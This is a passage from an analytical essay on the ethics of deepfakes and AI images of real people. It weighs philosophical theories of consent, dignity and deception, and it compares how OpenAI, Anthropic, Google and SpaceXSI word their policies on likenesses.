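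The content of such a fake can be true. In 2001 a tabloid published genuine photographs of the actress Portia de Rossi with her girlfriend. De Rossi was determined never to deny the relationship but was not ready to discuss it, and for several years she avoided the subject with reporters. A fake clip of her announcing that she was a lesbian would have forced her to confirm or deny it.

Illocutionary harm can occur even if nobody believes the fake, but it often depends on the possibility that someone might. De Rossi would have had to respond because serious newspapers would otherwise have treated the clip as news. A clear label would have removed much of that pressure. The pressure in these examples is illegitimate because someone fabricated the evidence. Public figures also have to respond to accurate stories they would rather ignore, and nobody thinks this always wrongs them.

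The most speculative injury is panoptic gaslighting, in which someone uses many slightly altered recordings to make a victim doubt their own memory. The mechanism has some experimental support. When psychologists showed participants fake footage of themselves cheating in a gambling game, the participants signed false confessions, and many invented reasons why they might have cheated. But panoptic gaslighting is a severe deceptive harm, because it works by making the depicted person, who is also the audience, believe something false.

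Rini and Cohen trace all of these injuries to "epistemic malfeasance", roughly the misuse of what people rely on for knowledge. That describes gaslighting well and forced denials fairly well. It describes virtual domination less well, because the members of the Reddit forum knew what they were watching. Virtual domination is also the only one of these injuries that would remain in full if every fake carried an unmissable label.

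### Whether dignity is too vague to guide rules

In a 2003 *British Medical Journal* editorial, *Dignity is a useless concept*, the bioethicist Ruth Macklin argued that dignity "means no more than respect for persons or their autonomy", so medical ethics could drop the word without losing anything. The psychologist Steven Pinker goes further and calls dignity relative and often harmful. Several legal scholars fear that judges can use such a vague word to disguise their own opinions. A company's reviewers could do the same with a rule against "degrading" images.

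One reply is that dignity is distinct from autonomy. *Human Dignity as a Component of a Long-Lasting and Widespread Conceptual Construct* uses the example of voluntary slavery. If respecting people's worth meant only respecting their choices, someone who freely agreed to become a slave would lose no dignity, which few people apart from some libertarians accept. The article adds that Macklin's strategy could also be used to dispense with rights, as Bentham and Marx wanted.

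The slavery example answers only half of Macklin's claim, which mentions respect for persons as well as autonomy. Macklin could say that slavery fails to respect persons without needing the word "dignity". *The death of dignity is greatly exaggerated* (2020), a review of the debate, finds that some replies misconstrued the claim. The choice of word makes little difference to a content rule, because a company that wrote "disrespectful" instead of "dignity" would still have to decide which pictures are disrespectful.

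The test cases provide a better reply. Neither the friend shown in armour nor the woman in the labelled sexual image agreed to the picture, so a rule based purely on autonomy has trouble explaining why only the sexual image is harmful. A defender of autonomy can answer that people have a stronger claim to control sexual depictions of themselves than pictures of themselves in armour. That seems right, but it needs an explanation. The obvious one is that the sexual image presents the woman as available for other people's use, and this relies on some idea of degradation.

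The legal scholar Tarunabh Khaitan accepts some of the criticisms and proposes a more definite idea of dignity as an expressive norm. On this view, an act violates someone's dignity because of the meaning it expresses, not because of its consequences. A reviewer then at least knows what to look for, but it is hard to decide who determines what a picture means.

### Who decides what is degrading

Killmister distinguishes between personal dignity, which depends on the standards people hold themselves to, and social dignity, which depends on what their society considers ennobling or debasing. This suggests that one could decide whether a picture is degrading either by asking the person in it or by asking what it would commonly mean to viewers.

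Asking whether the depicted person objects gives the right answer for the labelled sexual image if the woman knows about it and complains. This test spares reviewers from having to judge matters of taste, and it protects people whose standards differ from the majority's. Most viewers would see nothing wrong with a photograph edited to remove a Muslim woman's headscarf, but she might find it deeply humiliating.

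Relying on objections alone would let politicians veto their own caricatures. A prime minister drawn in a nappy, for example, may sincerely feel degraded. California came close to such a rule in 1899, when it banned newspaper caricatures that exposed a resident to "hatred, ridicule, or contempt", or that reflected on their honour or political motives. Richards and Solove call the law short-lived and ineffective, and the state repealed it in 1915.

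An AI system has to accept or refuse a request before the person depicted has seen the result, and some people, such as infants and people with advanced dementia, may never be able to object. *Dignity as recognition respect*, which discusses court cases about gravely ill infants, argues that dignity extends to people who cannot reason or make choices. If so, a degrading picture of them harms their dignity even if they never object.

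Shared social meaning is a better criterion for both test cases. When a cartoon shows a prime minister as a wailing baby, newspaper readers understand it as a comment on how the prime minister behaves in office. The cartoon is degrading because it makes the prime minister look ridiculous, but it withholds only esteem, which nobody is owed. The philosopher Adam Etinson similarly argues that a slap in the face is an affront to someone's social status but not necessarily to their human dignity. The labelled sexual image denies the woman recognition respect, because it treats her body as material for other people's pleasure regardless of her wishes. Unlike the cartoon, it makes no comment on anything she has done.

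A sexual caricature of a politician would be harder to classify because it could harm both esteem and recognition. That distinction already gives a company a reason to treat these two pictures differently, and the law's protection for insulting satire is a separate reason to be cautious about restricting cartoons.

Shared meaning has its own serious weakness because it can reflect prejudice. The fake video of Ramzan Kadyrov having sex with a man would be degrading in Chechnya largely because many people there despise gay men. A company that banned pictures of men kissing because a local audience finds them shameful would be endorsing that contempt. The company could still refuse the Kadyrov video because, like the labelled sexual image, it uses a real person in a sexual scene without their agreement. That reason would still apply if the other figure in the video were a woman.

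## Can an image wrong someone when nobody is deceived?

The philosopher Carl Öhman published the hardest version of the private sexual image case in 2020. A woman posts pictures and videos of herself online, and a man uses a program to turn them into a pornographic deepfake of her. The technology makes it impossible for her to find out or for him to share the video. He deceives nobody, and her job, friendships and peace of mind are unaffected. If he has wronged her, it is a bare wrong, like the stranger's visit to the empty house.

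Öhman thinks most people would say that the man did something wrong. But most people also accept sexual fantasies, which are likewise imagined scenes built from what someone has seen of a person. The deepfake may take more work, but extra work doesn't make a fantasy worse, and the software may need only a click. The video is also a lasting object, but that matters mainly because files can spread, and this one can't.

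Öhman's solution is to consider the wider practice rather than just the two individuals. Men make and watch most deepfake pornography, women appear in it, and the practice helps to reduce women to sexual objects. Fantasising is not one-sided in this way. The difference would explain why a sexual deepfake of Jennifer Lawrence seems worse than one of George W. Bush. But no single video makes the practice oppressive, so Öhman accepts the awkward consequence that the man's video, considered entirely on its own, is no worse than a fantasy. Mahr (2026), in *Sexualized deepfakes as a socio-technical continuation of gendered power*, also connects these images to gendered power, and argues that the central harm is making and circulating them without consent, not deceiving viewers.

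This gives an AI company a good reason for a ban, because a company that writes one rule for millions of users is regulating a practice. It explains the woman's own complaint less well. If she learned of the video, she would probably say that the man had done something to her, not that he had contributed slightly to a wider practice. Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Deepfakes at Face Value*, makes the point by changing the victim to a rich, white, heterosexual Western man, and expects most people to think that he is wronged too. Inequality can make the wrong more serious without being what makes the act wrong.

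Another option is to look for a hidden harm, perhaps that the man now sees the woman as a sexual object. Kirkpatrick answers with a case in which software picks its victims at random from public photographs, so the user never learns who the woman is or meets her, and her life goes no worse in any respect.

This discussion depends on the judgement that the man did something wrong, which not everyone shares. Öhman admits to having no data on what most people think (the section on sexual content covers surveys on sexual deepfakes). Almost everyone agrees that assaulting an unconscious person who never finds out is a grave wrong, but Kirkpatrick concedes that agreement about private deepfakes is weaker and that some people will see them as only a technological extension of fantasy. The theories below can explain the judgement to people who already share it, but they are unlikely to persuade anyone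 else.

### Control over how others see you

In *The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes*, De Ruiter (2021) argues that deepfakes are morally suspect but not always wrong. Whether one is wrong depends on whether the person shown would object, whether it deceives viewers, and what its maker intended. A deepfake is acceptable if the person agrees or is unlikely to disapprove, the maker announces that it is fake, and there is no malice. Malicious intent can make a deepfake wrong even when the other two conditions hold. De Ruiter imagines an extremist politician whose campaign team secretly orders a fake recording of him abusing a minority, to stir up ethnic tension and win votes. He has agreed to it and everyone can tell it is fake, so he can easily deny responsibility, but making it is still wrong.

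De Ruiter's theory depends mostly on the first factor. It starts from Kant's principle that nobody may treat people merely as means, because people have wills of their own. Making someone appear to do what they would refuse to do ignores their will. Many other wrongs also ignore a person's will, so de Ruiter adds a premise from the philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, that people are bodies rather than having them. Others know us by our faces and voices, and who we are in society depends partly on how they respond to what they see and hear. A hyper-realistic fake interferes with that process. De Ruiter concludes that people have a right to digital self-representation, which means nobody may turn data representing their face or voice into hyper-realistic footage that shows them in ways they would object to.

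Women depicted in such videos describe something like this. One of them, Kate, said that a Photoshopped picture can be obviously unreal, but that seeing her own face react and move made her panic and desperately want to say "That's not me!"

It is less clear that the theory covers Öhman's case. De Ruiter holds that a sexual deepfake wrongs the person in it even if she is the only one who sees it, but the woman in Öhman's case never sees hers. The Kantian premise applies if the man disregards what she would want. The premise about identity seems to require someone whose view of her could change, even if only the woman herself. Because the right concerns what a person *would* object to, it probably extends to images she never learns about, but in that case only the Kantian premise supports it.

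Story and Jenkins (2023) make the audience essential to the wrong. As Kirkpatrick presents their argument, people have an interest in managing their own relationships, such as being a colleague to one person and a lover to another. This requires some control over their social identity, meaning who others take them to be, so they have a right that others not tamper with it. Deliberately spreading a false representation of someone without their consent violates that right, so spreading a nonconsensual sexual deepfake is wrong unless something weightier justifies it.

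Tampering involves an intention to change how others see someone, and a man who keeps a deepfake video of a woman to himself may have no such intention. Story and Jenkins find private deepfakes worrying, partly because they may affect how the man treats the woman, but fantasies can do that too. They conclude that it is "not obvious" that he does anything inherently wrong.

Their theory covers the labelled sexual image if the picture changes how people see the woman even though they know it is fake. The experiments on warnings make that plausible, since fake videos still influenced many viewers who accepted that they were fake. Story and Jenkins also think realistic footage is especially threatening because it is harder to doubt than other falsehoods.

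Kirkpatrick offers a counterexample that involves no falsehood about what anyone did. A pornographic actor has performed a scene and agreed to its release. Someone films a body double re-enacting it frame by frame, then puts the actor's face on the double. The result is indistinguishable from the original, so viewers learn nothing new about the actor, and the actor's social identity does not change. Kirkpatrick still thinks the actor is wronged.

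Many people will agree, but perhaps for other reasons. The copy could take viewers and income from the actor's own work, and anyone who watched it would wrongly believe the actor had taken part in the filming. If the copy were free, clearly labelled and watched only by people who would not have paid for the original, they might feel less strongly that the actor had been wronged.

### Control over the use of your image

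Benn moves the wrong from what viewers think to the making of the picture. The argument has five steps:

1. Making pornography of someone requires that person's consent, in addition to any consent they gave to a sexual act.
2. A picture is "of" someone if they are identifiable in it, or if it has a material link to them, as a photograph does to the person in front of the camera.
3. Both connections can survive editing.
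4. Adding sexual content to an ordinary picture can turn it into pornography.
5. So making a sexual deepfake of someone without their consent wrongs them.

Benn supports the first step with the example of spy cameras in Airbnbs. The guests who had sex did nothing wrong and agreed to the sex, but they did not agree to be filmed. For the material link, Benn points out that a blurred photograph of your body from the neck down is still a photograph of you, even if you could not recognise yourself. Resemblance alone is not enough to make an image a picture of someone. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill. The ant has not drawn Churchill, because it has never seen him and does not mean to depict anyone.

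The third step relies on the history of photography. Victorian studios routinely removed freckles and slimmed waists, and phone filters now alter a picture before the user takes it, so there is no sharp boundary between a photograph and a doctored one. The fourth draws on Michael Rea's observation that the same nude photograph of Marilyn Monroe could be pornography in *Hustler* but not in *Life*.

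If the argument works, Öhman's man wrongs the woman as soon as the program finishes. The first step is the weakest support for that conclusion. A spy camera intrudes on something that really happened, whereas Benn accepts that a deepfake doesn't intrude on anyone's actual private affairs. Someone who thinks using a spy camera is wrong because it intrudes can accept the example and still deny that a private deepfake needs consent.

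Kirkpatrick tries to explain why permission matters even when nothing is lost. The explanation borrows from the philosopher David Owens the idea of an authority interest, an interest in having the say over what others may do, apart from any benefit that having the say brings. Suppose you promise a friend not to photograph him and then do it secretly. Nothing bad follows and he never finds out, but you have wronged him, because the promise had put the decision in his hands. The rest of the argument applies the idea to faces and voices:

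1. People have authority interests, and violating one is a wrong even when it does no harm.
2. People act in public through their faces and voices, so they have an authority interest in being the sole authors of the actions that appear under their identity.
3. A deepfake program uses a person's biometric features, the measurable details of face and voice, as raw material for a performance the person never gave.
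4. Whoever makes a deepfake without permission therefore usurps the person's authority, whether or not anyone watches.

The main analogy is a forged cheque. A owes B £50 and intends to pay. Before A does, B steals A's chequebook, forges A's signature on a cheque for exactly £50 and cashes it. B has received only what A owed, but has still wronged A by taking over a decision that was A's to make. Kirkpatrick adds that B would have wronged A even if B had died before reaching the bank. The copied pornographic scene is supposed to be wrong in the same way, because someone has forged the performance, even though its content is accurate. A disclaimer doesn't help, since admitting to a forgery does not make it permissible.

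American law already gives people some authority of this kind. In 1977 the Supreme Court sided with a human cannonball performer whose act a broadcaster had used without permission. His claim did not require anyone to have been deceived. But the court stressed his economic incentive to produce the act, and Kirkpatrick agrees that this kind of law, which focuses on commerce, does not explain why private or non-commercial uses are wrong.

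The forged cheque is a weaker analogy for an openly labelled deepfake than it first appears. A cheque is an instruction that only the account holder may give, and B makes the forgery to pass as A's. If B instead copies A's signature onto a sheet headed "my imitation of A's signature" and leaves it in a drawer, B does not seem to have usurped any authority. The labelled deepfake is more like this sheet than the cheque, because its maker does not attribute the performance to the person shown. Kirkpatrick replies that a forged signature is wrong even if the bank recognises it as fake, but in that case the forger was still trying to pass it off as genuine.

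A good label addresses the complaint "you made it look as if I did this", but not "you used my face for this", which is surely the complaint the woman in the labelled sexual image would make. Kirkpatrick is right that a disclaimer does not cure that wrong, but the reason has more to do with the image being a sexual depiction of her than with forgery.

In *Deepfake Technology and Individual Rights*, Sturino (2023) proposes the simplest theory, that people own their likenesses as private property. Sturino argues that if companies can own fictional characters (Disney bought Marvel for $4 billion), people can surely own their faces. Whether a deepfake is legitimate then depends only on whether the person depicted consented to the use of their likeness. Sturino prefers this test to defamation, which gives uncertain answers. For example, a fake video of a celebrity having ordinary sex with their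 spouse could plausibly be judged clearly defamatory, clearly not, or anything in between.

Property rights have limits, so Sturino allows people to publish someone's likeness without consent when doing so is vital to the public interest, as when the police are looking for a violent attacker. Sturino also accepts that if one identical twin agrees to appear in a deepfake and the other refuses, the one who refused has no claim, even though every viewer may recognise that twin's face.

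Sturino's theory counts every violation of a right as a harm, so it is not really about bare wrongs. It also leaves open whether making a deepfake purely for private use violates the right at all. Treating a face as property raises a further difficulty, because owners can sell what they own. On this view, a singer who had sold all rights in her likeness to a studio would have no grounds to complain if the studio used it in a sexual deepfake. Benn avoids this result by arguing that people cannot give blanket consent to sexual images of themselves, least of all by clicking "accept" on a website's terms.

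### Why sexual images seem worse

In 2024 Giorgia Meloni, Italy's prime minister, sought €100,000 in damages over pornographic deepfakes of her. Suppose the men accused of making them had instead made a video of her eating an apple. She would not have agreed to that either, but hardly anyone would think it as bad. *OnlyFans and Deep Fake Porn* (Räsänen, 2026) uses this contrast to argue against theories that rely on consent alone. The two videos differ only in that one is sexual, so if we judge them differently, the sexual content must matter.

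Räsänen then presents a dilemma. If sex is special, a private expression of love between two people, then it seems wrong to sell videos of it on OnlyFans, a subscription site where many performers publish sexual content. If sex is no more special than eating, then OnlyFans is fine, but a sexual deepfake is no worse than the apple video. Räsänen does not choose between these positions and argues only that people cannot consistently accept OnlyFans while judging sexual deepfakes worse than other deepfakes.

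One reply is that sexual deepfakes do more damage to reputations. Räsänen asks us to imagine a deeply racist society in which a fake video of someone talking to a person of another race would ruin them. We would blame the society's racism rather than anything in the video. People who see nothing shameful in having sex on camera should likewise blame viewers' prejudice for the damage to Meloni's reputation, but most of them think the deepfake is wrong for some other reason.

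The philosopher Fiona Woollard suggests that control over one's sexual life matters more than most other kinds of control. Räsänen answers that this could be true only if sex is special, which raises the problem with OnlyFans again.

That answer confuses two meanings of "special." Taking someone's kidney without permission is far worse than taking their pen, but that doesn't make it wrong to donate one. Kidneys are special in that their importance gives their owner a strong claim to decide what happens to them, and donors exercise that claim. Sex can be special in the same sense without having to be private or romantic. An OnlyFans performer decides how to appear sexually and to whom, and a deepfake takes that decision away.

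Räsänen could ask why sex should be treated like kidneys rather than apples. The best answer, as in the discussion of dignity, is based on degradation. The content of the image affects how strong the person's claim was, and consent determines whether the maker respected it.

### Whether consent theories forbid too much

The picture of a friend in costume is a good test of Sturino's theory, because the friend never agreed to it and almost nobody thinks it is wrong. Under the theory, the picture violates the friend's property right if it is realistic enough to count as a deepfake. Sturino deliberately makes the theory apply regardless of what a deepfake shows, and regards this as an advantage because it avoids arguments about which depictions are damaging. The public-interest exception doesn't cover the picture, because a joke in a group chat doesn't serve a vital public interest.

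Kirkpatrick takes the charge seriously and lists four ordinary uses of someone's image that a theory should allow: showing a hairdresser a photograph of a stranger, painting a celebrity from a photograph, drawing a crude caricature of a politician, and fantasising over a school yearbook. But if someone uses an image generator to put a friend in armour, the program works from the friend's actual face, just as in a sexual deepfake. Kirkpatrick could reply that this wrong is too slight to worry about, like stepping onto a neighbour's lawn to fetch a ball. That reply may be acceptable in a moral theory, but a company that based a rule on it would have to refuse a huge number of harmless requests or find another principle for sorting them.

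The other theories deal with the costume more easily. De Ruiter can ask whether the friend would object, and the friend almost certainly wouldn't. Story and Jenkins can say that a silly fake changes nothing socially significant about the friend. Benn's special requirement of consent doesn't apply because the picture isn't pornography. Benn suggests that other uses, such as advertisements and fake political speeches, may also require consent, but each would need its own argument.

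On De Ruiter's theory, a deepfake is wrong mainly because the person depicted objects to it. This is a problem when people object too readily, as a minister might to a realistic but obviously comic video about a broken promise. De Ruiter denies that people may fully determine how others represent them. Limiting their say to hyper-realistic footage allows humiliating cartoons, but realistic satire could still be judged wrong.

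### Depicting and simulating

Kirkpatrick allows the painting and the caricature because they depict a person, whereas a deepfake simulates one. This distinction combines two tests. The first is how the picture was made, since a caricaturist interprets the subject through skill and labour, while a deepfake program processes the subject's biometric data. The second is what the picture presents, since a caricature comments on its subject and does not purport to show something the subject did. Both tests classify ink drawings as depictions and face-swapped videos as simulations.

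Suppose someone asks for a humiliating cartoon, and a generator that has learned the prime minister's face from photographs draws the prime minister as a wailing baby in a nappy. This looks like simulation if we judge it by how it was made, because the user contributed a sentence and the software did the rest, but it is plainly a depiction if we judge it by what it shows. A newspaper cartoonist could draw an identical picture in ink. Any complaint the prime minister had about one would apply equally to the other, so it would be odd to permit only the ink version.

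Judging a picture by how it was made also excuses too much. Öhman considers a man who uses pen and paper to draw highly realistic pornographic pictures of women he has seen during the day, and perhaps destroys the drawings afterwards. Because the man uses his own skill, his pictures would count as depictions by that standard. But if a colleague found a drawing of herself, it would be little comfort to her that no algorithm had processed her face.

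The better test is therefore what the picture presents, but relying on it would contradict Kirkpatrick's claim that disclaimers make no difference. Whether a video purports to be a person's own performance depends partly on how its maker presents it. If the maker used a prominent label to make clear that it isn't one, the video would count as a depiction rather than a simulation.

One solution is to draw the line at realism, so that a depiction counts as a simulation if it looks or sounds like a recording of the person, whatever the caption says. De Ruiter's limit to hyper-realistic footage has a similar effect. This rule would permit the AI-drawn cartoon but still prohibit the labelled sexual image. To justify it, we need a reason why realism should matter to people who know the image is fake. Story and Jenkins offer the reason that realistic images are harder to put out of mind. But that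 reason depends on viewers, so it doesn't help the woman in Öhman's example.

Kirkpatrick's theory may not cover written stories. Kirkpatrick sometimes speaks of authority over any "identifying aspects" of a person, which could include a name, but the specific right concerns biometric features. If a chatbot writes the labelled crime story about the singer, the story uses neither her face nor her voice. On the narrower reading, the theory therefore gives no reason to object to that story, or to an explicit sexual story about a colleague, although the colleague might feel much the same about it as about a sexual picture of her.

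The concern with authorship can still apply to text. A story in which the singer commits a murder is a statement about her, whereas a chatbot trained on her letters to answer fans in her name produces statements that people will attribute to her. The chatbot comes close to what Kirkpatrick means by taking over someone's agency. The difference between depicting and simulating a person therefore also arises in prose, and it has little to do with biometric data.

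### Images from a model trained on millions of photographs

Benn's material link is clearest when someone uploads a photograph of a colleague and asks for a nude version, because the final picture derives from light that travelled from her body to a camera. But most modern generators learn from very large collections of photographs and can then produce a picture without copying any one of them.

When such a model generates a sexual image of an invented woman, every person in the training photographs has contributed something to it, however tiny. Benn notes in a footnote that if the chain from photograph to output never breaks, everyone whose picture helped to train the model could object to any pornography it makes. No company could obtain millions of consents for one picture, so all AI-made pornography would be wrong, even when it depicts no real person. Benn accepts that the chain can break.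 If a single pixel from your photograph is used to set the skin colour in a sexual image, you probably have no claim. Benn leaves the exact limit to future research.

A sensible test would be whether a person's photographs noticeably affect how the picture shows *that person*. One stranger's photographs among millions don't, since the invented woman would look the same without them. The photographs of a film star whose name appears in thousands of captions do, because the model has learned what she looks like and a user can generate her face by typing her name.

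The material link can also be missing from an image that is clearly of someone. A man might describe to the generator a colleague who has never appeared in any training photograph, and keep correcting the result until it looks exactly like her. Although no photograph of her was used, the image is obviously of her. It differs from the ant's trail, which was not of Churchill, because the man has seen his colleague and is trying to depict her.

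Benn leaves open in a footnote whether an intention to depict someone is enough, but says in the paper's conclusion that the argument can explain why purely synthetic pornography of an identifiable person is objectionable. Benn also thinks these images are rare, which seems increasingly unlikely now that anyone can make a picture by describing it. For generated images, it would be better to say that a picture is of someone if they are identifiable in it and its maker meant to show them. This definition also suits a company's filters, which can check a name, a description or an uploaded photograph, but cannot trace which training images a picture derives from.

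### When the wrong is complete

The theories differ on whether anything remains to happen, after someone makes a sexual deepfake, before its subject has been wronged.

| Basis of the theory | Is the wrong complete once the image exists? | Does the friend in costume wrong the friend? |
|---|---|---|
| Oppressive practice (Öhman) | No, a single private image is like a fantasy | No |
| Right to digital self-representation | Probably, if the person would have objected | No, the friend would not object |
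| Right against tampering with social identity | No, someone has to distribute it | No, nothing significant changes |
| Consent to pornography "of us" | Yes | No, it is not pornography |
| Authority over one's likeness | Yes | Yes, slightly, if AI made it from the friend's face |
| Likeness as property | Left open | Yes, if it is realistic |

Laws on intimate images differ in a similar way. American law makes it a crime to publish such images, which fits the theory of Story and Jenkins. The European ban applies even if nobody publishes the result, which fits the views of Benn and Kirkpatrick better.

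When the wrong occurs matters a great deal to an AI company, because its software makes the image. If the wrong is complete when the image is made, the company has already taken part in it. Removing the picture later can then only prevent further harm, and stopping users from sharing it would be no defence. On Story and Jenkins's theory, by contrast, a generator that somehow kept every picture private might be acceptable.

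They doubt that this is realistic, since perfectly secure storage is rare and deepfake apps are likely to come with a share button. A company also can't tell which users will keep a picture to themselves, so it has a reason to refuse sexual images of real people who have not consented, even if it thinks private creation is harmless in principle. The colleague in the private sexual image has a stronger complaint than Öhman's woman because the man has put her at risk. His computer, unlike Öhman's imaginary technology, can be hacked, lost or sold with the file still on it.

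## What the published policies forbid, and why

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXSI all publish rules on how users may depict real people. OpenAI's are the newest, in force since November 20, 2026. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which covers the Claude models, took effect on November 12, as its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) had announced in October. SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) dates from August 14 and covers Grok, the chatbot that xAI built and SpaceXSI now runs. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is the oldest, last changed in December 2024.

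The policies' broad headings are a poor guide to why a rule exists. All four companies forbid impersonation, but they classify it differently. OpenAI lists it with fraud and spam under "Empower people". Anthropic and Google list it under disinformation and misinformation, while SpaceXSI treats it as a violation of privacy or of the right of publicity, which is a person's right to control commercial use of their name and image. OpenAI puts its main clause on likenesses under privacy, next to a ban on facial recognition databases, although half of that clause concerns whether a picture could fool viewers.

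Asking what would lift a ban is a more reliable way to identify its ground. If a clear label would lift it, the ground is deception. If permission from the person shown would lift it, the ground is lack of consent. If neither would, and the clause concerns how someone treats or presents a person, the ground is degradation. A few bans would apply even if the content showed nobody real, so they have some other ground.

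The table applies this test to each company's main policy.

| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | SpaceXSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likeness in general | Use without consent that could confuse authenticity (consent and deception together) | Violating legal privacy rights (consent) | Using biometrics without legally required consent (consent) | Violating privacy or publicity rights (consent) |
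| Impersonation | Impersonation, listed with deceit and fraud (deception) | Impersonating people to mislead audiences (deception) | Impersonating people without disclosure, in order to deceive (deception) | Deceptive impersonation (deception) |
| Intimate imagery | Non-consensual intimate content (consent) | Non-consensual intimate imagery (consent); all sexually explicit content (other) | Non-consensual intimate imagery (consent); pornographic content (other) | Undressing real people or showing them in a sexual context (degradation, perhaps consent) |
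| Humiliation | Harassment and intimidation (degradation) | Shaming, humiliating or bullying people (degradation) | Bullying or insulting people (degradation) | Defamatory depictions and false light (deception and degradation together) |
| Satire and fiction | No clause | Exempt from an impersonation rule if clearly disclosed | Possible exception for artistic reasons | No clause |
| Politics | Campaigning, lobbying and election interference (other) | Content that falsely appears to come from a candidate or official; false or misleading political information (deception) | Misleading claims about democratic processes, in order to deceive (deception) | No specific clause |
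| The dead | No clause | No clause | Covered by the impersonation rule (deception) | No clause |

Some of these codes are debatable. Harassment usually means treatment that the target doesn't want, so the target's permission might lift a ban on it, as it does for the professor who asks a chatbot for a roast. The table lists harassment under degradation because a label wouldn't stop content from being harassment, and because the word describes a way of treating someone.

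### OpenAI's two conditions

OpenAI forbids using someone's likeness "without their consent in ways that could confuse authenticity". This rules out a depiction only if it both lacks consent and could mislead. A stricter rule would forbid any depiction that met either condition.

On its own, the clause would allow the labelled sexual image, since the prominent notice prevents confusion. It would also allow the fake food-bank photograph if the senator approved it. OpenAI closes both gaps with other clauses. Its ban on non-consensual intimate content applies whether or not the content is presented as authentic, and its bans on deceit and political campaigning apply even if the person depicted consents.

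The clause still leaves a gap for labelled pictures that are neither sexual nor political. Suppose the person editing out a Muslim woman's headscarf stamps "AI-generated" across the picture. She didn't consent, but nobody could mistake the picture for a real one, and most reviewers wouldn't call it intimate content. The ban on harassment might cover it if the maker wanted to torment her, but nothing in the usage policies clearly forbids it if the maker was only curious.

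It is also unclear whether the clause applies to writing. OpenAI describes a likeness as "including" a photorealistic image or voice, so other features could count too. The labelled crime story uses only the singer's name and what the public knows about her. But the clause would not forbid the story either way, because the label prevents confusion.

### Stricter rules in OpenAI's other documents

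Besides the usage policies, OpenAI's customers accept its *Service terms* (2026), which were updated a week before the current usage policies took effect. The terms contain a separate rule for "Visual Capabilities", OpenAI's name for its models' ability to accept images and videos from users. They forbid using these capabilities to reproduce any person's likeness "without express consent and all necessary rights". The rule doesn't mention authenticity, so labelling the likeness as AI-generated would not satisfy it.

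The same document has a rule for Prompt-to-Voice, a feature that lets OpenAI's business customers create synthetic voices from written descriptions. Customers may not reproduce anyone's voice without express consent, and they must also disclose that the speech is AI-generated. The lack of either one is therefore enough to break the rule.

OpenAI's July 2025 guidance, *Creating images and videos in line with our policies*, forbade users to edit images or videos of real people without their explicit consent.

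| OpenAI rule | Is a clear label enough? | Is permission enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Usage policies, on likenesses | Yes | Yes |
| Service terms, on uploaded images and videos | No | Yes, with "all necessary rights" |
| Service terms, on synthetic voices | No | No, the customer needs both |
| 2025 guidance, on editing pictures of real people | No | Yes |

A user who has ChatGPT add a suit of armour to a friend's photograph and shares the result in a group chat complies with OpenAI's usage policies, because everyone there can see it's a joke. But the user still breaks the service terms unless the friend expressly agreed beforehand, and few people would think to ask.

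OpenAI gives the service terms priority over a customer's "Agreement" if the two conflict. It defines the Agreement as the terms of use, the services agreement or any other agreement that governs the customer's use. The definition doesn't name the usage policies, and a passage on customised chatbots lists "the Agreement and our Usage Policies" separately. Lawyers could argue about whether the service terms also take priority over the usage policies, but it probably matters little in practice. Both clauses only prohibit things, so a careful user has to satisfy both. For uploaded pictures, the usage policies' wording about authenticity therefore makes no difference, because the service terms forbid the depiction whether or not it could cause confusion about authenticity.

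OpenAI is much less strict about pictures generated from a typed request than about edits to existing photographs. For generated pictures, it lets public figures opt out. Under the 2025 guidance, a user could generate a picture of a senator by name without anyone's permission, but needed her explicit consent to edit an existing photograph of her, even if the results looked the same.

Benn's idea of a material link would justify some difference, since only the edited picture starts from a photograph of the senator. A more likely explanation is that an image generator can draw a celebrity from a name but usually needs a photograph to draw somebody's colleague, so a consent rule for uploads mainly protects private people.

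OpenAI may have withdrawn the 2025 guidance, which predates its October 2025 reorganisation of the usage policies. But its service terms still require consent for uploaded pictures. Those terms are also slightly out of date, since they still explain what happens when someone uploads a Sora "cameo", although OpenAI shut Sora down in April 2026.

### Google's policy and its help pages

Google forbids impersonating someone, living or dead, "without explicit disclosure, in order to deceive". A user breaks this rule only by both leaving out the disclosure and meaning to deceive. The rule doesn't depend on consent. The main policy mentions consent only in its rules on intimate imagery, tracking people, and using personal data or biometrics "without legally-required consent". That last rule depends on local law, so if no law requires the friend's consent to the armour picture, the picture doesn't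 break the policy.

By contrast, a Google help page on enforcement, with almost the same title as the company's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, lists examples of activity that suggests misuse. One is trying to generate content that violates privacy, "including using someone's image without their consent". The example mentions neither deception nor what the law requires.

Another help page lets people complain to Google if someone else has used its Gemini app to generate or alter their likeness without their explicit consent. The complaint doesn't have to allege that anyone was misled or that the picture is sexual. The friend in costume could therefore file one, though Google might not act on it, since it says only that such pictures "may violate" its policy.

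To use the procedure, a person must be at least 18, live in a region where Google offers selfie verification, and pass a check that they are the person in the picture. They upload one image or video, and Google's system rejects it if Google's AI didn't make it. Google doesn't accept complaints about audio. If it upholds a complaint, it may restrict the account of the user who made the picture. Complainants can't use the form to ask for the picture's removal, and Google doesn't tell them how its investigation is going.

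The main policy therefore treats an ordinary fake mostly as a problem of deception, while the complaint form treats it as a problem of consent. A user who reads only the policy could reasonably think a label is enough. The two pages could be reconciled if missing consent only prompts a review and Google then decides the case under the policy. Google doesn't explain whether it works this way.

### Intent to deceive and risk of deception

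OpenAI's likeness clause applies to any use that "could" confuse, so it covers misleading depictions regardless of intent. Google's impersonation clause covers only depictions meant to deceive.

The difference matters when someone makes and shares an unlabelled fake clip of a minister to get attention and doesn't care whether anyone believes it. OpenAI's clause applies, because viewers could be confused and the minister didn't agree. Google's clause arguably doesn't, because the poster wasn't trying to deceive anyone. Google's clause also doesn't cover someone who adds a disclosure but hopes viewers will overlook it, because that person has met the requirement to disclose despite meaning to deceive.

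Anthropic's impersonation clause depends on purpose, since it covers users who impersonate someone "to falsely attribute content or mislead audiences about its origin". Another Anthropic clause forbids creating "deceptive or misleading information" about a person, which seems to cover misleading content whatever its maker intended. SpaceXSI forbids "deceptively impersonating a real person" without saying whether intent matters, and separately forbids misleading others about one's use of AI.

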